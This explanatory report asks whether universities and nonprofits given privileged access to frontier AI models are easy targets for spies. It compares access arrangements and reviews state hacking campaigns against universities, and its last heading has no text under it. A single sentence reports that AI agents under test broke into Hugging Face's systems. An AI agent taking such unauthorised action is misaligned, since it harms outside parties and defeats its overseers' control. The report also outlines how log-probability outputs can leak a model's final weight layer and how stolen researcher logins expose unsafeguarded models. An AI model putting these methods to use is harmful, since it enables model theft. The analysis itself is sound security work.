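# Are universities and research nonprofits easier targets than AI laboratories for spies after AI models?

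## What outside researchers are given and what their institutions would hold

AI laboratories are companies that develop the most capable AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their own models and also let some outsiders study them, sometimes before public release. Many of these outsiders work for a university or nonprofit, the host institution, which supplies their offices, accounts and computers. An intruder who gets into the host institution may therefore get at whatever the laboratory has shared with researchers there.

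Laboratories give the risk of theft as one reason for sharing little with outside researchers. The thief may be a state-sponsored actor, meaning a hacking group or agent working for or directed by a government, or an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who steals or helps others to steal. A university looks easier to rob than a company with a security department, because its buildings are open and it has a yearly turnover of people. But that matters only if the university has something worth stealing, so the first thing to establish about any institution is what it would hold.

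Spies would most want the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. Most outside research does not involve handing over this file, and spies cannot steal it from an institution that never received it.

### Who asks for access, and for what

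Privileged access is any access beyond what customers get. It can mean an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, a view of the model's internal workings, or the weights themselves. The people who seek it work in university groups, nonprofits that specialise in testing models, and policy institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, had contributors from across much of the field, including researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Yale, and staff of the testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and of policy institutes such as GovAI.

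Press reports can misstate the legal status of these organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as companies, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit and Transluce is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also a nonprofit. Goodfire is a company that builds tools for looking inside models. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers and also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Anyone deciding on its access should check its current registration rather than assume it is a charity. Faculty, another evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

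*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes four jobs that evaluators do. They test whether a model, before the developer adds safeguards, could enable large-scale harm, such as by helping with a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. They also look for unwanted tendencies such as deception or sabotage, test the safeguards by attacking them, and measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. A customer account is poorly suited to most of this work because, when the public version refuses a request, the tester learns something about the refusal but little about what the model could have done.

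*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the developer is about to release. Some of the worst failures can happen earlier, while the laboratory is using the model internally. Outsiders have also often had little time for testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

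### Why laboratories limit it

Laboratories seldom cite spying as their only reason for limiting what they share with outside researchers. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The commercial concern can be the main one. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Better security at METR would not address this concern, which is about what readers of the published report would learn.

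Laboratories also police their employees' contact with outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article.

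When a laboratory refuses access "for security", it helps to know which loss it is worried about. A rival might read a training method in a published paper. An evaluator who works for several laboratories might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise. A foreign intelligence service might copy files from a university server, which is the only one of these cases where the outcome depends on the host institution's networks.

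Advocates of wider access acknowledge the risk. Charnock and colleagues call a leak of proprietary information by evaluators unlikely, and think laboratories can contain it with temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, personnel screening and supervised reading rooms. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. The comparison is fair for documents but fits the weights less well, because someone with a copy of the weights can run the model, whereas an auditor cannot reproduce a company from its accounts.

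### Black box, grey box, white box

Researchers describe the depth of access by how much of the model's inside a person can see.

With **black-box access**, the researcher sends prompts to a model and reads its output, but sees none of the numbers inside the model. The output sometimes includes the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer.

**Grey-box access** lets a researcher see part of the model's inner workings. The researcher may receive log-probabilities (the model's scores for how likely each possible next word is) or some of the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt).

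**White-box access** means full access to the model. The researcher can see all the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the output, and can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

Researchers don't fully agree on what these terms mean. Hurel and colleagues count the weights themselves as part of white-box access, and they allow some fine-tuning at the grey-box level. Charnock and colleagues define white-box access by what the researcher can do, and note that a laboratory can offer some of these tools through a programming interface without releasing the weights. The person judging an application for "white-box access" therefore has to ask whether it is a request for the weights, the most valuable file the company owns, or only for remote tools.

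Black-box access can still be harmful. A researcher who can only send prompts may be sending them to an unreleased model whose refusals have been trained out and whose filters are off. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. A thief with the evaluator's password could do the same.

### Three arrangements, and what a thief would find under each

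Depth says what the researcher can see. For a burglar it matters more where the model runs.

With a **hosted copy**, the host institution stores and runs the weights on its own computers. At a university, these may be a shared cluster, a set of linked computers that many research groups use through the same queue and storage. A stricter institution might use a secure enclave, a computing environment that admits only named users and controls everything that leaves it.

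Under **remote access**, the laboratory runs the model. The researcher sends it prompts over the network from the host institution and gets the results back.

In **on-site work**, the researcher uses the laboratory's equipment on its premises, and the host institution's computers are not involved, at least in principle.

The table shows what an intruder would get by breaking into the host institution in each case. Distillation, a term used in one entry, means training a new model on another model's outputs to copy that model's abilities without having its weights.

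| At the host institution | Hosted copy | Remote access | On-site work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The complete file | None; they stay on the laboratory's servers | None |
| Login credentials | Accounts on the machines that store the weights | Passwords, keys and tokens that open the laboratory's service until someone revokes them | None for the laboratory's systems, provided that its devices and accounts stay on its premises |
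| Outputs usable for distillation | As many as the thief cares to generate from the stolen weights | Saved transcripts, plus new outputs for as long as a stolen login works | Only what the laboratory has let the researcher take away |
| Activations | Any, since the thief can compute them | Those that the researcher received and saved | None, unless the laboratory has let the researcher export them |
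| Unpublished weaknesses of the model | Test results, working attacks on the safeguards, draft papers | The same | Drafts and notes that have left the premises, and whatever the researcher remembers |
| Email | Correspondence with the laboratory, contracts, names and schedules | The same | The same, if the researcher keeps using the employer's account |

Only one column includes the weights. The last two rows, which people tend to overlook, are nearly the same for a hosted copy and remote access. A group that has spent two months finding ways past a model's safeguards has a list of working attacks, and that list can sit in a shared folder even if the group never had access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues class such knowledge as security-critical because adversaries could use it if it leaked. It becomes less useful once the laboratory has repaired the fault, so the risk is mostly between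 discovery and repair.

Email is less valuable in itself, but an attacker can use it to learn who at the laboratory deals with which researcher and about what. Those details help in forging a convincing message that asks someone to log in again.

On-site work also has a practical weak point. If the laboratory issues a laptop and the researcher takes it back to the host institution, part of the laboratory's network is now there, and the third column starts to resemble the second.

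### What a stolen login delivers

When a researcher uses a model remotely, the researcher's computer sends a prompt to the laboratory's server together with a credential, usually a long secret string called a key or token. The server checks the credential, looks up what that account may do, runs the prompt through the model on the laboratory's own machines and sends back the result. The server uses the model's weights to compute the reply but does not send them. A thief who copies the credential can send prompts as if he were the researcher and gets the same sort of reply. To obtain the weights, he would also need something more, such as a flaw in the server that lets him move from the interface to the storage behind it, or an account with permission to download them.

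Someone who steals a credential can reach whatever its account can reach. Hurel and colleagues give an example from outside AI research. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen tokens from a chatbot, made by the software company Salesloft, that many firms had connected to their customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data. The accounts were allowed to read that data, so the attackers didn't need to break in again. If a laboratory gives an outside researcher one login for the model, the internal documents and the source code, whoever steals that login gets access to all three.

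A thief with only a login can still question an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, and collect its answers for distillation. Hurel and colleagues class large-scale distillation as a form of model theft, and cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used mass automated querying to distil its models. But OpenAI's complaint concerned abuse of its ordinary service, not a break-in, and a competitor can get a released model's outputs by posing as a customer. A researcher's stolen login adds access to the unreleased model and any extras, such as raw chains of thought or log-probabilities.

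Those extras can also give away a small part of the weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*, with *V* rows and *d* columns. The result, *z = Wh*, is a score for each of the *V* word-pieces in the model's vocabulary. Because *d* is much smaller than *V*, every list of scores lies in the same *d*-dimensional slice of a *V*-dimensional space. Someone who collects more than *d* full lists of scores can find *d*, the width of the model, by measuring how many dimensions the lists span, and can also recover *W* up to an unknown change of coordinates. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated a theft of this kind on a commercial model in 2024. It yields only one layer out of many, and a laboratory can make it harder by returning fewer scores, so it is a limited exception to the rule.

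A laboratory also has time to respond to a stolen login, unlike a stolen file. It can see the queries, slow them down, notice activity at odd hours and cancel the credential. That helps only if someone is watching and if accounts are closed when projects end. Hurel and colleagues treat logins that outlast the authorised period as a separate risk, which they call access persistence.

### The RUSI taskforce

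The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security institute, has made the most direct attempt so far to list the dangers of outside access. Its Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from the laboratories. Hurel and colleagues published the results in May 2026.

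They arrive at seven categories of risk:

- model theft, by copying the weights or by distillation
- capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about the training process to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behaviour
- jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence

The paper also contains a matrix that rates the severity of each of these risks for each type of access. The ratings came out of the workshops and later comments, so they reflect how much informed people fear each risk, not how many incidents have occurred. The authors write that "some of the threats are hypothetical", while little evidence about others is public.

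The cases that Hurel and colleagues use as illustrations support this caution. The person accused of stealing Google's AI secrets was a Google employee. The DeepSeek affair involved an ordinary service for customers, and the Salesloft theft involved a software supplier. The example given for access persistence is a folder that an Anthropic contractor had left open on the internet, with no sign that anyone misused it. Only one case involves a model that a developer had given to outside researchers. In February 2023, Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the episode as accidental exposure, with no adversary behind it.

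Google, an AI laboratory with an interest in how strict the rules for access become, supported the project, though the paper carries a disclaimer that its views need not be Google's. Still, the paper rejects blanket restrictions on outside access and recommends protections fitted to each kind of access. It also warns against treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous, because limited access can help an attacker gain more. For someone assessing a university or a nonprofit, the paper is most useful as a checklist, and it contains no evidence on how often such institutions lose what laboratories entrust to them.

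### Outside access since September 2026

Until this autumn most outside evaluators worked remotely, often with only black-box access. The laboratories moved towards on-site work because of an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on its premises, initially for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

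In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture, through Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, and is paying for the work. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*,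 a Reuters report, states that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The hardware includes work laptops, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News reports that Anthropic may have the same three categories removed from METR's publications. The difference matters for security because METR's staff would never learn the architecture under CNA's account, but under UA.News's they may know it and have to keep it secret, which would make them more interesting to a spy.

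METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up for outside evaluators. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The chapter may contain sensitive material, but SecureBio does not need the model's weights to review it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols for the programme. A team of six will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models with its own software platform,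 so outside code will enter the laboratory as well as outside people.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI will pay for the computing. They will get a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI reviews and approves each person beforehand and can screen for security problems, which the host institution would otherwise have to do. Transluce says this is not employee-like access.

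Others have made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. These objections concern independence. For protection against theft alone, the narrow terms are an advantage, because spies who breach an evaluator cannot take material it never received.

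None of the terms published so far provide for a copy of the weights on an outside institution's computers. METR or Transluce would have drafts, email, and knowledgeable staff in its own offices, which is closer to the last column of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any university group among their evaluators. A university group studying an unreleased model is therefore more likely to do so remotely, on its own computers and through accounts that its university manages.

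## What state intrusions into universities show

State-sponsored hackers have been breaking into university networks for years, looking for anything from submarine technology to electronic books. Prosecutors, security companies and one victim have published accounts of four campaigns and tied three of them to a government. The accounts leave little doubt that foreign governments want university research, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely any one university is to have something stolen.

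### UNC6508, 2023 to 2025

The best documented recent case began on a server for medical surveys. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), of Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, describe a group that they call UNC6508 and link to China in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*. Google uses the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised", when several intrusions seem related but analysts have not matched them to a known organisation. UNC6508 targeted clinics, academic centres, military health institutions and health regulators in North America, and broke into several institutions in the United States and Canada. Google does not name the victims, but it reconstructs the intrusion at one of them, a medical research university.

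In September 2023 the intruders got into the university's REDCap server, which was reachable from the internet. REDCap is web software that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. Google could not confirm how the group got in, but it saw the group probing several institutions' servers for old, vulnerable versions of REDCap. According to Cybersecurity Dive, REDCap had issued critical fixes in 2023 for flaws that let an outsider run code on the server. However, administrators can keep old versions running beside the current one, so a server can remain vulnerable after an update.

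Once inside, the intruders looked for the passwords that the server used to reach its databases. They left a small web page through which they could upload more files. Three months later they installed custom malware, which Google calls INFINITERED. It worked by altering REDCap's files.

The malware copied the username and password of everyone who logged in, encrypted them and hid them in a database table that normally holds session records. When an administrator installed a new version of REDCap, the malware wrote itself into the upgrade package, so upgrading did not remove it. It also checked every visitor's browser cookie for a certain marker and ran any commands that followed it, so in network traffic the attackers' commands looked much like visits to the survey site.

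After collecting passwords this way for more than a year, the intruders found one that also worked for an administrator account for the university's email and office software. Google recommends a second login step for administrators and different passwords for different systems. Either measure could have stopped the group at this point.

The intruders used the administrator account to create a mail rule named "Patroit". Organisations use such rules to manage messages that contain certain words or number patterns, for example to stop payment card numbers from leaving by email. This one searched sent and received messages for keywords and addresses, and sent a hidden copy of every match to a Gmail account the group controlled. Such a rule covers every user in a unit of the organisation by default. Google had not seen a China-linked group steal data this way before.

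The keywords covered military strategy, geopolitics, advanced technology and medical research. The group pursued subjects including artificial intelligence, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and US command operations in the Indo-Pacific. Several keywords were misspelled, which suggests someone kept the list by hand. One keyword was chikungunya, a viral disease that broke out in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025, so somebody may still have been adding to the list nearly two years after the break-in. Google saw activity until November 2025, 26 months after the group first entered.

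The group also disguised its location by logging in to the administrator account and to Gmail only from IP addresses in the United States, one of which belonged to a hijacked home router. An alert for logins from abroad would not have gone off.

An AI group on such a campus is exposed mainly because it shares a mail system with the medical school, so the intruders could copy its members' email even if the group had never used REDCap. If a laboratory had emailed the group an access key for an unreleased model, and the message had contained one of the keywords, the intruders would have obtained the key. They would also have obtained the drafts, names and schedules in any other matching message. They would not have obtained the model's weights, because the file is too large to email.

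Google published the subjects of the keywords but not the messages that matched them. The case is good evidence that UNC6508 wanted AI research, but it does not show how much the group obtained.

Whitsell and colleagues have high confidence that UNC6508 carried out the intrusions, because the campaigns used overlapping infrastructure and the same malware against similar victims. The attribution to China is less firm because it depends more on how well the keywords fit Chinese interests and past Chinese espionage. That evidence is reasonable, but it does not identify an agency or a person. Google also sells security products and recommends some of them in the report. But it runs Gmail and could shut the account that was receiving the stolen messages, which gave it a better view than most investigators get.

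### Google's second report on the group

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered UNC6508 again on 8 September 2026. In June, AI had been one subject among many. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google now described a campaign aimed specifically at proprietary AI research in academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

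The new report also linked the group to an unusual tactic, in which hackers installed an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in cloud systems they had already broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this appeals to hackers because the victim pays for the computing and no commercial AI company can see the prompts. Press accounts differ on how sure Google is of the link. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* presents it as something Google observed, while Ticong and SiliconANGLE write that Google suspects UNC6508. It is safer to rely on the more cautious account and treat the link as a suspicion.

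If the suspicion is right, it matters for any institution that wants a hosted copy. Hackers who can set up a model on someone else's machines could also use stolen weights, and they might run them on the institution's own machines instead of copying them elsewhere. But a large unreleased model would need many processors at once, so running it would be easier to spot than running a small open-weight model. Ticong advises research institutions to trace any unexplained use of processors to a known project and user.

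According to Google's report, quoted by Gizmodo, the group is also "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". A university team that studies safeguards keeps notes on such vulnerabilities.

### The Mabna Institute

The largest known campaign against universities mostly targeted published work. In March 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected with the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran. Two of them had founded it in about 2013 to help Iranian universities and research organisations access foreign scientific material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*. Prosecutors say it worked for Iranian universities and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian state whose work includes gathering intelligence.

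The hackers used spear phishing, which means sending an email written for a particular person to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. They targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000, at 144 universities in the United States and 176 in 21 other countries. They used the stolen passwords to log in as the professors. The campaign ran from about 2013 until at least December 2017.

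In August 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment with eight more defendants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) raises the number of foreign universities to 178 and leaves the other university figures unchanged. No trial has yet tested the accusations in either indictment. In 2018 prosecutors called the original nine defendants fugitives.

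The hackers took about 31.5 terabytes of data from the universities. The Justice Department says the material included academic journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books. Any subscriber could read much of it, so the volume is a poor guide to the harm. One website sold copies to customers in Iran, and another sold access to university online libraries through professors' accounts. The department's figure of 3.4 billion dollars is what American universities had spent to obtain and access such material, and it does not measure the damage.

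A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so the data stolen in the Mabna case equals nearly sixteen such files. But the hackers took it from 322 universities over more than four years, averaging a little under 100 gigabytes from each, or about a twentieth of one file. The case therefore does not show whether a university would notice two terabytes leaving at once.

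The Mabna Institute's victims included more universities than companies, but its founders had set it up to obtain academic material, which universities hold. The long list of universities therefore doesn't show that they were easier to steal from than companies. The same hackers also allegedly broke into email accounts at 53 companies and at least five US federal and state agencies.

### Naval research in 2019

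In March 2019 iDefense, a cybersecurity unit of the consulting firm Accenture, reported that Chinese hackers had targeted at least 27 universities in the United States, Canada and Southeast Asia in search of maritime technology with military uses. The targets included MIT and the universities of Hawaii and Washington, and the campaign dated back to at least April 2017, according to Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Targeted 27 Universities to Steal Maritime Research, Report Finds* (2019).

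Here too the hackers used spear phishing. ITPro's *Chinese hackers target maritime military secrets and blitz other global companies* describes how they posed as partner universities and sent messages that, when opened, started a program that gave the hackers access to stored research. The disguise made sense because nearly all the universities had links to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a nonprofit research centre in Massachusetts, and researchers who work on joint projects expect files from people they have never met. A message that appears to come from an AI laboratory's research staff could exploit the same expectation in a university group that studies AI models.

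It is unclear how far the hackers got into the universities described as "targeted." iDefense found the universities by noticing that their networks were contacting servers in China that the hacking group controlled, according to *Chinese Hackers Target Universities in Pursuit of Maritime Military Secrets*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. A computer that contacts such a server has probably run the hackers' program, not just received a suspicious email. But the contact does not show what the hackers found or whether they took anything. Woods Hole told reporters that it had seen no evidence of a breach, according to WBUR's *Woods Hole, MIT Targeted By Chinese Hackers* (2019).

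iDefense made its attribution with moderate to high confidence, ITPro reports. Researchers at FireEye, another security company that had studied the same hackers, called the findings generally consistent with their own. So two companies broadly agreed on who the hackers were, while neither the number of universities that lost research nor the amount was public.

### The Australian National University

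The fullest account by a victim comes from the Australian National University (ANU), which in October 2019 published a 20-page report on the breach of its network. In early November 2018, an intruder sent a spear phishing email that worked without the recipient clicking on a link or opening an attachment. The intruder then targeted the part of the network that held personnel, finance and student records. Most of the activity ended in mid-December, and an attempt to regain access in February 2019 failed.

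The intruder copied an unknown number of records. The university at first assumed the worst, that it had lost 19 years of data, but later concluded that it had lost much less. The student newspaper ANU Observer put the amount at about 700 megabytes in *Report Reveals Data Breach was "a Diamond Heist"*. The records at risk included bank details, tax file numbers and passport details. The intruder had access to more systems than it used, but the investigators found no sign that it had opened research files or shown any interest in them.

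Spies can use personnel records to pick out people to deceive or recruit. For assessing a university's handling of AI models, the ANU case shows how well intruders can hide but provides little evidence about research theft.

The university named no culprit and was "not able to attribute" the attack, as Times Higher Education's *Personal data seized in Australian National University hack* reported at the time. People often connect the attack with China because of an earlier breach at the same university, which became public in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Australian National University* (2018) lists China as the suspected sponsor of that earlier breach. But the university's report says the intruder of November 2018 had different characteristics from the earlier one. The skill involved is consistent with either a state or a capable criminal group.

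Much of what the university learned about the intrusion came from luck. In November, a firewall change happened to shut the intruder out of a computer they had been using as a base. The Strategist's *Lessons from the ANU cyberattack* explains that the intruder had been erasing traces and had not yet finished on that machine. Without the change, the report would have contained little forensic detail. The university's staff also missed a chance to discover the wider intrusion when they cut off one compromised computer but took it for an isolated problem, according to iTnews' *ANU hackers built 'shadow ecosystem' to stay hidden for six weeks*. The university found the first signs of the whole intrusion in April 2019, about five months after it began, while searching its network for threats.

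The intruder at ANU had skill and money, but also benefited from ordinary neglect. The university was still running old email systems and servers with expired trial software, according to Bushell-Embling (2019) in *ANU outlines "shockingly sophisticated" cyber attack*.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Way in | Time undetected | What the intruders took | How firm the attribution is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
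| UNC6508 | A survey server open to the internet; exact method unconfirmed | More than a year; activity from September 2023 to November 2025 | Passwords, and emails that matched keywords on defence, technology and medicine | Google has high confidence in the group; the link to China relies partly on its interests |
| Mabna Institute | Spear phishing, then logins with professors' passwords | Campaign of more than four years; no figure for single universities | About 31.5 terabytes, including journals, theses and electronic books | Named defendants in a US indictment; no trial |
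| Naval research | Spear phishing in the name of partner universities | Unknown; campaign from at least April 2017, public in March 2019 | Unknown | Moderate to high confidence at iDefense; FireEye's intelligence broadly agrees |
| ANU | An email that worked without a click | About six weeks of activity; first signs after about five months | An unknown number of staff and student records, perhaps 700 megabytes | None |

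The table leaves out theft by visitors and staff, who need not break in, and intrusions into policy institutes.

Three of the four campaigns began with an email, and in the fourth the most damage came from a reused password. Researchers with remote access to a model are vulnerable to the same methods because they depend on email and passwords. The cases are less informative about the risk to a copy of a model hosted at a university. None of the published accounts describes an intruder on a shared cluster, so they don't show whether the people who read a university's email could also have reached its large research files.

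The third column also needs some caution, because the 26 months at the medical research university and the six weeks at ANU measure different things. UNC6508 stayed because it wanted a continuing supply of messages. The intruder at ANU wanted one set of databases and was largely finished after copying from them. A university that finds intruders within two months would have prevented most of UNC6508's collection, but it could still have lost everything the ANU intruder wanted.

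### Why the cases do not give a rate

These cases can't establish how often universities get hacked, though it may well be all the time.

Suppose that there are *N* universities and that state-sponsored actors break into a share *p* of them in some period. Someone notices a share *d* of those break-ins, and a share *q* of the ones that people notice becomes public. The number of public cases is then

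*N* × *p* × *d* × *q*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 4,000 universities and ten public cases. If a quarter of all break-ins become public (*d* × *q* = 0.25), the ten cases imply that spies got into 1 per cent of universities. If only one in forty becomes public (*d* × *q* = 0.025), the same ten cases imply 10 per cent. The number of public cases depends on the product of the break-in rate, *d* and *q*, so we can't work out the break-in rate from the count alone. Comparisons with companies have the same problem. If more universities than companies appear in the news, spies may be breaking into more of them, or universities may be disclosing break-ins more often.

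These intrusions suggest that *d* is well below one. ANU's vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, said that the university would not have detected the second breach without the upgrades it had made after the first, according to Times Higher Education. The hackers at the medical research university went unnoticed for more than a year. In the naval case, an outside company found the affected universities by watching the hackers' servers.

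Universities that discover an intrusion may not disclose it, and published reports may not name the victims. Schmidt believed that ANU's report was the first of its kind that an Australian institution had made public, according to Bushell-Embling. Google's detailed report on UNC6508 withheld the victims' names. iDefense also left names out of its report but gave them privately to the Wall Street Journal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scope of MUDCARP Attacks Highlight Third-Party Risk*. These few examples do not show how many universities keep intrusions secret.

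Universities have understandable reasons for saying little about intrusions. ANU delayed its announcement because advisers warned that the news would attract other attackers. The ANU Observer reports that someone attempted an attack within an hour of the announcement, and that the university stopped it. Publicity can also put off donors, students and research partners, including any laboratory considering sharing a model.

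Many countries require organisations to notify a regulator or the people affected when they lose personal data, and ANU reported its breach to Australia's information commissioner. A university that loses model transcripts may have no such duty unless its contract with the laboratory creates one. Theft of research therefore probably appears in the public record less often than theft of student records, even if it is just as common.

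Detected cases can make intruders' average stay look shorter or longer than it is. The average leaves out intruders nobody has found yet, which makes it too short. But a university that throws an intruder out on the first day has little to report, and a security company is more likely to write up an intrusion that lasted two years, which makes the average too long. The evidence supports the claim that a state-sponsored actor can stay inside a research institution for more than two years, but not that this is typical.

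The Mabna indictment comes closest to giving a rate, though it is a rate for accounts. The hackers got into about 8,000 accounts out of more than 100,000, so at most 8 per cent of their targets. If each attempt had succeeded independently with that probability, a group of ten people, all of them targets, would have had a chance of up to

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

of losing at least one account. This shows why a low success rate per person gives little comfort to a group in which everyone has a login for the same model. It should not serve as a forecast. The hackers were trying professors in every field between 2013 and 2017, the attempts were surely not independent, and the indictment does not say how many universities the hackers attacked without getting in.

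A university that says it has never had such a breach may therefore have good defences, or it may not have looked. One that can describe an intrusion in detail has at least shown that it can find one. Anyone assessing a university would learn more by asking when it last searched its networks for intruders, who did the search and how far back its records go. At the medical research university, records that went back only 90 days would not have shown in November 2025 how the hackers got in during September 2023.

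A university's partnerships can also make it a target. In the naval case, the common factor was a connection to Woods Hole, and the hackers used the trust between institutions to get their messages opened. A small AI group whose network held little of interest to spies may become a target when a laboratory announces a partnership with it. Its record of past intrusions, even if complete, may understate the new risk because it covers a time when the group had less to steal.

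### No model weights among the stolen goods

None of these cases involves the theft of model weights from a university. They involve email, passwords, personal records and academic publications, and the hackers may also have obtained naval research.

In the closest example in Google's September report, extortionists stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid, according to SiliconANGLE. SiliconANGLE does not specify what kind of model it was, and the thieves wanted money. Still, the case shows that criminals already consider models worth stealing from organisations that are not AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that both spies and extortionists increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, well beyond AI companies.

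The lack of a publicly confirmed theft of such weights from a university is weak evidence that universities would protect them well. Most universities have never held the weights of an unreleased model from a leading laboratory, so thieves have probably had almost no opportunity to steal them. Universities that run large models on their own machines can use open-weight ones, which a spy can download without breaking in. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights from a laboratory either, although laboratories have held such files for years.

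There is more evidence about remote access. Hackers working for states have repeatedly stolen university passwords and read university email. With these, they could impersonate a researcher unless the laboratory also checks the device or asks for a second proof of identity. A laboratory that gives a university group a login is relying on university accounts, and the Mabna hackers allegedly took over about 8,000 of them.

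## How to check campus networks and accounts

Universities keep their networks open on purpose. Students bring their own computers, professors share systems with colleagues abroad, and scientific instruments produce files far too large to email. A company can forbid most of this, but a university that did so would struggle to do research. Someone assessing a university group needs to find out which open parts of the network affect the group's work. If the group has remote access, these are mainly the accounts and laptops its members use to reach the laboratory's model. If it holds a hosted copy, the assessor also needs to check how a very large file could leave the network.

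### Servers, laptops and logins

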